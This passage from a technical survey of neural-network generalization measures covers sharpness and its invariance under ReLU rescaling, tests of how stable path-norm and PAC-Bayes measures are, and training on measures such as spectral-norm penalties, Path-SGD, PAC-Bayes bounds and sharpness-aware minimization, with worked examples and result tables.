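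Without the threshold, the regret of the best measure falls from 0.132 to 0.071, but the networks it selects may be worse. A network that has learned very little has probably not moved far from its initial weights, and small changes to its weights barely affect its loss. Sharpness times distance would therefore be very low for such a network, and its gap would also be small. The measure could have low regret because it selects networks that have learned too little to be useful.

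#### Different architectures, different winners

The best family of measures changed with the architecture. In the main analysis, the information criteria had the lowest average regret on the simple network (0.173), the gradient measures on the ResNet (0.307) and calibration on NiN (0.136). On the ResNet, even the best family was only slightly better than a random choice, which had a regret of 0.364.

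The severity of the corruption also mattered, as none of the five best individual measures at the mildest level was among the five best at the next level. However, each of these comparisons used only four or five groups of networks. All the evidence comes from convolutional networks on small images, and the researchers don't extend their conclusions to transformers, larger datasets or natural changes in the data.

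One recommendation is to check a measure in the setting where someone plans to use it. For damaged images, this means training several networks and testing them on labelled images with similar damage. Anyone with those images can use them to choose a network directly, so the measure saves effort only if it also works for later networks or other kinds of damage.

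## Stability when the network's behaviour barely changes

Dziugaite and colleagues filtered out pairs of networks whose gaps were too close to order reliably, but these pairs can test a measure's stability. A measure should have nearly the same value for two networks with nearly the same error, and exactly the same value if the networks compute the same function. Rank correlations and sign-errors don't test this because they ignore how much a measure changes.

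### Rescaling a ReLU network

A ReLU unit passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into 0, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. If the next layer's weights are ten times smaller, the network's output doesn't change. The first section's example had one hidden unit, with an incoming weight $w_1$ and an outgoing weight $w_2$:

$$f(x)=w_2\max(w_1x,\,0)$$

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is the squared error. Both networks then have zero loss.

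| Quantity | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 |
| Sharpness (largest loss after a nudge of length 0.1) | 0.021 | 1.00 |
| Sum of the loss curvatures | 4 | 200.02 |
| Sharpness, with nudges relative to weight size | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The path norm is the same for both, as the first section showed. Sharpness rises almost fiftyfold because a change of 0.1 can now double the second weight or reduce it to zero.

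Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this symmetry to argue against flatness. They proved that for any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network where the loss has nonzero curvature, there is another minimum that computes the same function and has arbitrarily large curvature. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many of the curvatures at once. For sharpness based on nudges, they shrank one layer until its length equalled the size of the nudge. The nudge can then set the layer's weights to zero, as in the example, which makes the output constant.

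An older definition measures flatness by the size of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays nearly the same. Dinh and colleagues showed that this region is infinitely large around every minimum, so its size can't be used to compare minima. In the example, the region is a band along the curve $w_1w_2=1$, which gets thinner as $w_1$ grows but never ends.

Rescaling is also one of the few ways to change sharpness alone. It can raise sharpness by any factor without changing the gap, so plain sharpness can't be the cause of the gap. Sharpness may still be a useful correlate, and Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima that ordinary training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. But the correlation depends on which of the equivalent versions of each network is measured, and *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes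 that rescaling can change it arbitrarily.

### Sharpness relative to the size of the weights

The usual reply is to make each nudge relative to the weight it changes. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define *adaptive sharpness* as

$$\max_{\sum_i(\nu_i/w_i)^2\le\rho^2}\ \hat L(w+\nu)-\hat L(w)$$

A weight of 10 may then move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the relative changes in the two weights of the example, the loss after the nudge is $((1+e_1)(1+e_2)-1)^2$. This formula doesn't contain the weights themselves, so the last row of the table has the same value twice. Kwon and colleagues prove that this invariance holds for any rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged. The version of sharpness in the first section, which lets each weight move by a fraction of its size plus a constant, is only approximately invariant, because the constant matters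 for small weights.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, had reached a similar idea from a PAC-Bayes bound. Adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to a layer with weights $W$ has two costs:

$$H\sigma^2+\frac{\lVert W\rVert^2}{2\lambda\sigma^2}$$

The term $H\sigma^2$ is the rise in training loss, where $H$ is the sum of the layer's curvatures. The other term comes from the divergence between posterior and prior, and $\lambda$ is a constant in the bound. More noise raises the loss and lowers the divergence. At the best $\sigma^2$, the total is proportional to $\sqrt{\lVert W\rVert^2H}$. Summing this over the layers gives the measure. For the weights (1, 1), it is √(1 × 2) + √(1 × 2) = 2.83. For (10, 0.1), it is √(100 × 0.02) + √(0.01 × 200), also 2.83. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also multiplies flatness by the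 squared weight norm to cancel the rescaling of whole layers.

Correcting for the rescaling of whole layers isn't enough. Suppose a network has two hidden units and all four weights are 1. If we multiply one unit's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, then do the opposite to the other unit, the function stays the same. But the squared norm of each layer rises from 2 to 100.01, and no rescaling of whole layers can bring both back to 2. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that bounds built from matrix norms therefore have the same flaw as plain sharpness. Their full measure gives every row and column of a weight matrix its own noise scale.

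#### What invariance adds to the correlation

Kwon and colleagues compared the two kinds of sharpness on networks that differed in four hyperparameters.

| Score | Plain sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| τ, all networks | 0.174 | 0.636 |
| Batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Dropout | 0.102 | −0.092 |
| Ψ | 0.259 | 0.429 |

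The whole improvement in Ψ from adaptive sharpness comes from weight decay. Stronger weight decay shrinks the weights, so a perturbation of fixed length becomes larger relative to them, and plain sharpness probably rises for that reason while the gap falls. Adaptive sharpness removes this effect of scale. It improves Ψ little for batch size or learning rate and is slightly worse than plain sharpness for dropout.

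Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger networks. They checked that it stays invariant under the further kinds of rescaling that normalization layers allow in ResNets and vision transformers. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but the correlation between test error and adaptive sharpness was close to zero or negative.

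They also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated, but across all the ResNets τ was only 0.30 or even −0.36. Sharpness depended mostly on the learning rate and fell as the rate rose, whether or not a higher rate reduced test error.

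Two invariant definitions of sharpness can rank the same models in opposite orders. Andriushchenko and colleagues analyze a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. Coefficients of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) have sums of 1 and 1.2 but maxima of 1 and 0.6, so the first model is sharper in the worst case and the second is sharper on average. The sum is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better when many do.

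Invariance to rescaling also does not answer a more general objection from Dinh and colleagues, that one can write the same functions in other coordinates. If a program stored $\eta$ and used $\eta^3$ as the weight, a 10% increase in $\eta$ would increase the weight by 33%. Adaptive sharpness would then have a different value for the same function. This matters less in practice, since researchers can agree to compute sharpness in the usual coordinates, but a minimum is still flat only relative to that choice of coordinates.

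#### The same problem in PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds compare distributions over weights, so rescaling affects them too. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate this with the one-unit network. The prior on each weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the posterior adds normal noise to each trained weight, with standard deviation equal to the weight's size. The KL divergence between posterior and prior is 1 for the weights (1, 1) and about 99 for (10, 0.1), although the two posteriors produce the same distribution over functions.

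To fix this, they search for the rescaling with the smallest divergence, and they prove that the bound remains valid even though the search comes after training. For the usual priors centred on zero, there is a single best rescaling, and an algorithm that adjusts one hidden unit at a time will find it. On fully connected MNIST networks and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million weights, the search typically cut the divergence to a quarter of its original value and halved the bound.

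### Changing the optimizer or the learning rate

The path norm passes the rescaling test, which is one reason Zhang and Louis chose it for a harder test. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing, with training sets of 100 to 50,000 pictures. Their three experiments differed only in the optimizer or the learning rate.

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm | As the training set grows |
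|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1 | changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts at 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls about ten-thousandfold |

Switching from SGD to Adam at the same learning rate changed the path norm about a millionfold, while the test error barely moved. Dividing by the margin did not remove the differences.

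Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation from linear regression. When there are more weights than examples, many solutions fit the data, and the one that training reaches determines whether a given norm keeps growing with more data or levels off. The optimizer and learning rate may similarly determine which solution a deep network reaches.

Changing the learning rate can also reverse the direction of a measure's trend. In another experiment, networks were trained with SGD on 10,000 images with varying shares of wrong labels. At a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as the share of wrong labels grew. At 0.1, it was close to zero and rose.

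#### Drift after the training set is fitted

A measure can also keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100%. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, ResNet-50 fitted FashionMNIST after about 27 epochs, and its path norm then slowly declined from around 500. With Adam, it needed about 114 epochs, and the path norm climbed from about 0.01 to 1, still rising after the fit. The networks' errors remained comparable. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network's scores grow, and Adam seems to amplify that growth.

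Stopping every network at the same loss, as Jiang and colleagues did, limits this drift. Zhang and Louis similarly recommend comparing networks at the same milestone, such as the first epoch with 100% training accuracy.

#### A steadier measure that can't tell datasets apart

The PAC-Bayes *origin* measure, named for its prior centred on zero weights, reacts less to such changes:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{4\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{n}{\delta}+10}$$

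Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\sigma$ is the size of the posterior's noise. The measure is steadier than the path norm, but in the wrong-label experiments at a learning rate of 0.01, it still ranged from about 3.6 to 4.7 with Adam and from 12 to 13 with SGD.

The measure's more serious failure is that it barely distinguishes between datasets. With the architecture and hyperparameters fixed, Zhang and Louis computed it on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error differed clearly between the three, and as the training set grew it fell fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10. The measure had nearly the same values and slopes on all three, so it can't explain why handwritten digits are easier to learn than colour photographs. The marginal-likelihood PAC-Bayes bound, which depends on the architecture and the data but not on the trained weights, ranked the three datasets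 correctly.

### An instability score

To compare many measures, Zhang and Louis define the *conditional measure spread*. It takes every pair of networks whose test errors differ by at most a tolerance, such as one percentage point, and computes

$$\text{spread}=\text{median of }\lvert\ln C_r-\ln C_s\rvert$$

where $C_r$ and $C_s$ are the two networks' values of the measure. Suppose three networks have test errors of 8.0%, 8.5% and 8.8%, and the measure is 10, 20 and 40. The three differences are 0.69, 0.69 and 1.39, so the spread is 0.69, which means that the measure typically differs by a factor of 2 between networks of equal quality. A second version of the score subtracts the spread among networks that differ only in their random seed.

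The experiments used three architectures, two datasets (FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10), seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. The table gives median scores for a tolerance of one point.

| Measure | Spread | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes origin, noise relative to each weight | 0.084 | 1.1 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.2 |
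| PAC-Bayes origin | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Weight norm | 0.895 | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initial weights | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.467 | about 10²⁸ |

The path norm typically varies about threefold between networks with the same error. That is still a lot, but the millionfold change was an extreme case. Training stopped early for all these networks, at either 100% training accuracy or a cross-entropy of 0.01, so drift long after a network fits the data can't be the only source of instability.

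The score is better for studying one measure in several settings than for ranking measures with different formulas, because squaring a measure doubles its spread but leaves every ranking the same. The product of spectral norms multiplies one factor per layer, so moderate differences in the factors compound. On CIFAR-10 its spread was 3.6 for Network-in-Network, the shallowest of the three architectures, and 161.8 for a network with 121 layers.

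### A learning rate that grows without changing the network

Zhang and Louis also use an exact symmetry that applies to an entire training run. A network is *scale-invariant* if multiplying all its weights by any positive number leaves its outputs unchanged. Many modern networks are nearly scale-invariant because their normalization layers rescale the signals regardless of the size of the weights.

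If the weights of such a network double, the loss stays the same but its slope halves, since the same change in the function now needs a step twice as long. In general,

$$\nabla L(c\,\theta)=\tfrac1c\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

for weights $\theta$ and any positive number $c$. To follow the same course at twice the size, training must take steps twice as long along a slope half as steep, so the learning rate must be four times as large. For a scale of $c$, it must be $c^2$ times as large.

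In ordinary training with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, without momentum, weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda\eta$ at every step. A run without weight decay computes the same function at every step if its learning rate grows by a factor of $1/(1-\lambda\eta)^2$ per step. Its weights then grow by an extra factor of $1/(1-\lambda\eta)$ per step relative to the original run. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the learning rate grows by 0.01% per step. After 100,000 steps, the learning rate is about 22,000 times larger than in the original run, and the weights are about 148 times larger.

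Zhang and Louis build on work by Li and Arora to prove a version with momentum, in which weight decay may also shrink gradually instead of disappearing. Their proof treats a training step as an operation on the current and previous weights and learning rates. Multiplying the weights by $c$ and the learning rates by $c^2$ gives the same result whether it is done before or after the step. They can therefore insert such rescalings between steps without changing the network's function.

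They tested the result on a fully connected MNIST network with normalization layers and a frozen final layer. As they increased the growth rate, the test error stayed almost flat, while the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude. The path norm stays the same when one layer's increase cancels another's decrease, but here no layer shrinks to compensate. Rescaling each normalized layer to a standard size before computing the measure fixes this. Merging batch normalization into the neighbouring weights, as Jiang and colleagues did, has a similar effect.

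### When a measure ought to change

Optimizers and learning rates do affect generalization, which is an obvious objection to these tests. The rule of thumb for learning rate predicted the gap well in the 2019 study, and a measure that never responded to the learning rate would miss that effect. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the learned function changes in a way that matters. They object to measures that vary widely while the test error and the predictions stay essentially fixed.

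However, their instability score matches networks by test error, not by predictions, and networks with equal test error can behave differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues used copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same sentences, changing only the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test sentences, but on one set of harder examples their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. A measure that differed between these copies might have detected a real difference in behaviour, although adaptive sharpness did not, as its correlation with the errors never exceeded 0.04. When a measure differs between two networks with equal test error, that is therefore only a reason to suspect the measure, whereas it would always be a fault if the networks had identical outputs.

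One of Zhang and Louis's experiments counts against another defence of the path norm, that a low value is enough for good generalization without being necessary. On this defence, the path norm would explain why the networks trained with Adam generalize, but not those trained with SGD. Zhang and Louis shuffled the pixels of MNIST images differently in training and testing, which left a fully connected network with a test error close to 50%, near random guessing. Its path norm ranged from 0.105 to 6.632, depending on the optimizer and the stopping rule, and was sometimes lower than in networks with a 3% error on unshuffled images. A low path norm therefore doesn't guarantee good generalization by itself, though theorems that use it include other factors.

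Some existing corrections make measures more stable. Scaling the noise to each weight reduces the typical variation of the PAC-Bayes origin measure from a factor of 1.7 to 1.1. But a measure can easily be stable if it responds to very little, such as the number of weights, which has a perfect score. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this and ask anyone who proposes a measure to report how it responds to a change of optimizer or learning rate, to continued training after the network fits the data, and to a harder dataset. The number of weights passes the first two checks and fails the third. The marginal-likelihood bound does well on all three, but it has the same value for every optimizer, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

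## Training a network to lower the measure

Rank correlations and stability tests describe networks that somebody has already trained. The second criterion concerns what happens when the measure becomes part of the training. Ordinary training changes the weights $w$ to reduce the training loss $\hat L(w)$. To try out a measure $C$ as a training objective, one reduces

$$\hat L(w)+\lambda\,C(w)$$

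instead, where λ sets how strongly the measure counts. The measure meets the criterion if the resulting networks have lower test error than networks trained without it, once the researcher has tuned both kinds of training.

The comparison uses test error instead of the gap because a penalty can always shrink the gap by stopping the network from learning. A mild version of this happened to Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*. They trained an image classifier on STL-10, a dataset with only 5,000 training pictures, in batches of 4,096. One of their methods was adversarial training, which also trains on pictures altered slightly to raise the loss. It gave the smallest gap, 1.5 points against 9.6 for ordinary training, and also the lowest test accuracy, 67.6% against 68.6%. (They recorded the smallest gap that occurred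 once test accuracy had passed 67%.)

### Slope, cost and a fair baseline

Training uses gradients, so the measure needs a useful one. The number of weights doesn't have one, and neither does the number of errors on blended images, which made up half of the winning entry in the 2020 competition, because counts change in jumps. Norms are easy to differentiate. Sharpness is harder, since computing it already requires a search for the small weight change that increases the loss most.

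Computing time matters more here than in a correlation study, which computes each measure once per network. Training needs the measure's gradient at every step, often for hundreds of thousands of steps. A measure that took five minutes to compute, the limit per network in the 2020 competition, would be far too slow to use as a penalty.

A fair baseline is the hardest of the three to arrange. A new penalty adds at least one setting, and a researcher who tries six values of it without tuning the old method gives the new method six chances to do well and the old method only one. Extra computing time also gives the new method an advantage, because the old one might have improved with longer training too.

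### Why a failed attempt proves little

If the penalty doesn't help, Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why the measure may still be related to generalization. The penalty may change the loss surface so that training has more trouble finding a good minimum. Training may also fail to lower the measure, in which case the experiment didn't test it. Computing the measure at the end of the run shows whether this happened.

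Their other reason, which they consider more serious, is implicit regularization, the tendency of the training algorithm itself to reach some solutions rather than others. If SGD already finds networks with a low path norm, adding a path-norm penalty will have little effect, even if the low path norm is why those networks generalize. Nobody can run a control experiment without implicit regularization, because there is no way to turn it off.

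An improvement in generalization is also ambiguous evidence. Adding a penalty changes the whole course of training, so the improvement may come from a side effect instead of the lower value of the measure. Most of the cases below have this problem.

### Weight decay and the spectral norm

The oldest penalty is weight decay, which uses half the sum of all the squared weights:

$$C(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2$$

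The derivative of half the sum of the squared weights with respect to each weight is the weight itself, so every gradient descent step on this measure shrinks all the weights by the same fraction. This takes almost no computation.

Yoshida and Miyato proposed penalizing only the largest stretching factor of each layer:

$$C(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i\sigma(W_i)^2$$

where $\sigma(W_i)$ is the layer's spectral norm. Their reasoning starts from the fact that a ReLU network is linear in a small neighbourhood of any given image. Near that image, the network is just the product of its weight matrices with some of the rows switched off. Switching rows off can't increase the stretching, so the output can change by at most the product of the layers' spectral norms times the change in the input. This limit holds for every image, including those the network has never seen.

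Weight decay shrinks a layer in every direction, while the spectral penalty shrinks it only in the direction it stretches most. For example, a layer might stretch its input threefold in one direction and leave it unchanged in another. If the learning rate times λ is 0.01, a step of weight decay reduces the factors 3 and 1 to 2.97 and 0.99. A step of the spectral penalty reduces the 3 to 2.97 and leaves the 1 unchanged. Yoshida and Miyato argue that weight decay can destroy useful information by shrinking every direction.

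Computing a spectral norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so the method estimates it. It keeps one vector per layer and multiplies it by the weight matrix and then by its transpose. Repeating this turns the vector toward the direction the matrix stretches most. Because the vector carries over from one training step to the next, one repetition per step was enough.

The table gives their test accuracies in percent.

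| Network and dataset | Batch size | No penalty | Weight decay | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
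| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

The spectral penalty gave higher test accuracy than no penalty in all eight cases. It beat weight decay in all four cases with large batches, but in only two of the four with small ones. Weight decay improved accuracy by more than four points in two of the small-batch cases and did not improve it in the other two. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. On a test set of 10,000 images, an accuracy of 67% has a sampling error of about half a point, more than the 0.3-point difference between the two penalties on Network-in-Network. Yoshida and Miyato also used one strength for each penalty across all eight cases, so tuning weight decay separately for each network might have reduced the spectral penalty's advantage.

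These gains are hard to reconcile with the 2019 correlation study, where the bound built from spectral norms tended to rise as the gap shrank, whichever of the seven hyperparameters was varied. Stronger weight decay, for example, usually went with a smaller gap but tended to go with a higher bound. So a penalty on the weights can improve a network even while its spectral bound rises.

Normalization layers may explain part of this. In the scale-invariant networks of the previous section, weight decay can help only through the effect of small weights on the size of later training steps.

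### Path-SGD

The path norm led to a different kind of method. In *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015), nothing is added to the loss. Instead, the method changes what counts as a small step. Ordinary gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given change in the weights. Path-SGD approximates the step that lowers it most for a given change in the products of weights along the network's paths. Each weight $w_e$ gets its own step size:

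$$w_e\leftarrow w_e-\frac{\eta}{\gamma_e}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_e},\qquad \gamma_e=\sum_{\text{paths through }e}\ \prod_{k\neq e}w_k^2$$

where the product runs over the other weights on each path.

The one-unit network from the previous section shows the difference. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, with output 1 for input 1. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the loss falls by 1 for each unit the output rises.

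| Starting weights | After an SGD step | New output | After a Path-SGD step | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 |
| (10, 0.1) | (10.01, 1.1) | 11.01 | (11, 0.11) | 1.21 |

Starting from the unbalanced weights, SGD barely changes the large weight and multiplies the small one by eleven, so the output is far too high. Path-SGD gives the same new function from both starting points, and Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro prove that this holds in general. Computing the $\gamma$ values takes about as long as processing one extra training example per step, so with batches of 100 each step takes roughly 1% longer.

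The Path-SGD experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. When training started from unbalanced weights, the errors of SGD and AdaGrad (an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight) were in many cases too large to fit on the plots. From balanced weights, Path-SGD's final test error was sometimes considerably lower than that of SGD and AdaGrad, though SGD did slightly better on CIFAR-100. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) extends the positive results to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

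This evidence tests the path norm only indirectly. Path-SGD limits how far the path products move in each step but does not push the path norm down. Better results could come from easier optimization just as well as from a preference for networks with low path norms. The step sizes compared were powers of ten, so the baselines may have missed their best settings. Path-SGD might also add little to newer networks. *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) derives it and batch normalization as special cases of a single framework, and batch normalization soon became common in image classifiers.

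### Minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound is a natural training objective because it already combines the training error with a penalty. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, minimized the average training loss of the posterior $Q$ plus the limit on the gap given in the first section, which grows with the divergence between $Q$ and the prior $P$. The posterior had a separate amount of noise for each weight, and gradient descent adjusted both its centre and the noise. The prior was centred at the random starting weights. They also optimized its width, which added a small penalty to the bound.

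Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks with SGD to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, then ran 200,000 further steps to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound on the error. For a network with 600 hidden units, whose VC dimension may be as high as 26 million, the final bound was 16.1%.

In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) used training objectives based on bounds that are tighter when errors are small. For example, if the randomized network has a training error of 2% and the divergence term divided by the number of examples is 0.01, the inequality behind the older objective limits the error to 9.1%, while the inequality behind the newer ones limits it to 5.2%. The researchers also trained the prior $P$, using half of the training data (70% in some runs) to find good weights for its centre. They computed the bound, which they call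 a *risk certificate*, from the remaining examples.

The table lists certificates and test errors in percent. "Plain" is the test error of ordinary training. The first three rows come from Dziugaite and Roy. The others come from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues and use the objective that gave the tightest certificates on MNIST.

| Set-up | Plain | Trained on the bound | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
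| Two-class MNIST, three hidden layers | 1.3 | 3.2 | 20.1 |
| Two-class MNIST, random labels | 50.8 | 50.3 | 135.2 |
| MNIST, convolutional, random prior | 0.9 | 5.1 | 21.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional, trained prior | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, trained prior | 14.1 | 14.6 | 18.1 |

In every row with true labels, training on the bound made the test error worse. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, it roughly doubled the error of networks that already had low test error. The divergence term keeps training from fully fitting the data because it penalizes every move away from the prior. With a random prior, the randomized MNIST network still misclassified 5.4% of its training images, while ordinary training misclassified almost none.

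The trained prior closes most of the difference, but it leaves little for training on the bound to improve. On MNIST, the prior network had a test error of 1.04%, and training on the bound did not change it. The divergence between the networks before and after this training was only a few units, which the bound divides by 30,000 examples. The 1.6% certificate is therefore close to an ordinary estimate from held-out data, here the half of the training set not used to train the prior.

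In the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, only one randomized network trained on any of their three bound-derived objectives had a lower test error than ordinary training. It was a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10, and its error was lower by a quarter of a percentage point. The method mostly fails to improve performance, but it provides a network with a guarantee on its error without using a test set. A user who needs that guarantee might accept half a percentage point of extra error.

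In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, with different learning rates, dropout rates and prior widths, networks with lower values of the same certificate clearly tended to have lower test errors. This relationship was most consistent among the best networks. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the certificate to choose their settings without a validation set.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

The most successful attempt to train on a generalization measure is sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, started from a theorem of the form

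$$L(w)\le\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\hat L(w+\epsilon)+h\!\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\rho^2}\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss on new data, ρ is the size of the largest nudge and $h$ is some increasing function. The first term is the training loss plus the sharpness. They replaced the second, whose exact form depends on details of the proof, with ordinary weight decay. SAM therefore minimizes the worst training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights.

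Finding the worst nudge exactly would require a search at every step, so SAM approximates it. For a very small nudge, the loss rises fastest along the gradient. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move a distance ρ in the direction of that gradient, uphill.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient.

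A small example has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss

$$\hat L=\tfrac12\,(10a^2+b^2)$$

so that the surface is ten times as curved along $a$ as along $b$. Start at $a=b=1$ with ρ = 0.1. The gradient is (10, 1), and its length is about 10.05. The uphill move is therefore (0.0995, 0.00995), which leads to the point (1.0995, 1.00995). The gradient there is (10.995, 1.010). Compared with an ordinary step, the push back toward the minimum has grown by about 10% in the steep direction and 1% in the flat one. With a learning rate of 0.05, an ordinary step leads to (0.500, 0.950) and a SAM step to (0.450, 0.9495).

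This bowl has the same curvature everywhere, so SAM cannot find a flatter place in it. SAM's preference for flatness appears near the bottom. At $a=0.01$ and $b=0$, the ordinary gradient along $a$ is 0.1. SAM first moves uphill to $a=0.11$, where the gradient is 1.1, eleven times as large. In the flat direction, the same step from $b=0.01$ leads to a gradient of only 0.11. So SAM keeps jumping across a steep valley but nearly settles in a flat one. Networks with many weights usually have long connected valleys of good solutions, and the jumps gradually move the weights along the valley toward its wider parts.

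Step 3 leaves out the terms that arise because the worst nudge changes with the weights. Foret and colleagues included these terms in one experiment and, to their surprise, got worse results. They also checked that SAM lowered sharpness. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature at the end was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM.

#### What SAM gains

SAM computes two gradients per step, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Foret and colleagues allowed for this by also running the baseline for twice as many epochs and reporting the better of its two results. SAM had the lower test error in every case. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the error of a PyramidNet (a deep image network) with basic data augmentation from 19.7% to 14.6%. With stronger augmentation and an additional regularizer, the error fell only from 10.6%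 to 10.3%. SAM helps less when other methods already regularize the network, as one would expect from the argument about implicit regularization.

On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, their table compares runs with equal numbers of epochs, which favours SAM, but it also has enough results to compare runs at equal computation. The next table compares each SAM run with the best ordinary run that used at most twice as many epochs. All numbers are test errors in percent.

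| Network | SAM, 100 epochs | Ordinary, up to 200 | SAM, 200 epochs | Ordinary, up to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 | 22.3 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 19.2 | 20.3 | 18.5 | 20.3 |

At the smaller budget, SAM was slightly worse than ordinary training on the smallest network and better on the two larger ones. At the larger budget, it was better on all three by about one to two points. The deeper networks got worse between 200 and 400 epochs with ordinary training but kept improving with SAM.

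The largest gains came when some training labels were wrong. When Foret and colleagues gave random labels to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a small ResNet reached 26.2% test accuracy with SGD and 77.9% with SAM, which was close to the accuracy of the best method designed for noisy labels at the time.

When several processors share a batch in SAM, each one computes its own nudge to the weights from its own $m$ examples. Smaller values of $m$ gave better test results. Sharpness computed with small $m$ also predicted the gap better on two of the 2020 competition's tasks, as measured by the mutual information score. The theorem concerns a single nudge for the whole training set, so the version of SAM that works best minimizes a rather different quantity from the one that motivated it.

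*When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) compares two methods, on both image and language tasks. One is SAM, and the other averages the weights from many points in training, which takes less computation. The paper notes that earlier work had tested the two on almost entirely different problems, so it was unclear which was better. It also describes both as highly sensitive to their hyperparameters, such as SAM's ρ. Foret and colleagues suggest 0.05 as a default, but they tuned ρ for their main results.

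### Whether SAM works because of flatness

SAM lowers both sharpness and test error, but this doesn't show that lower sharpness causes the lower test error. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, built cases simple enough to check whether it does.

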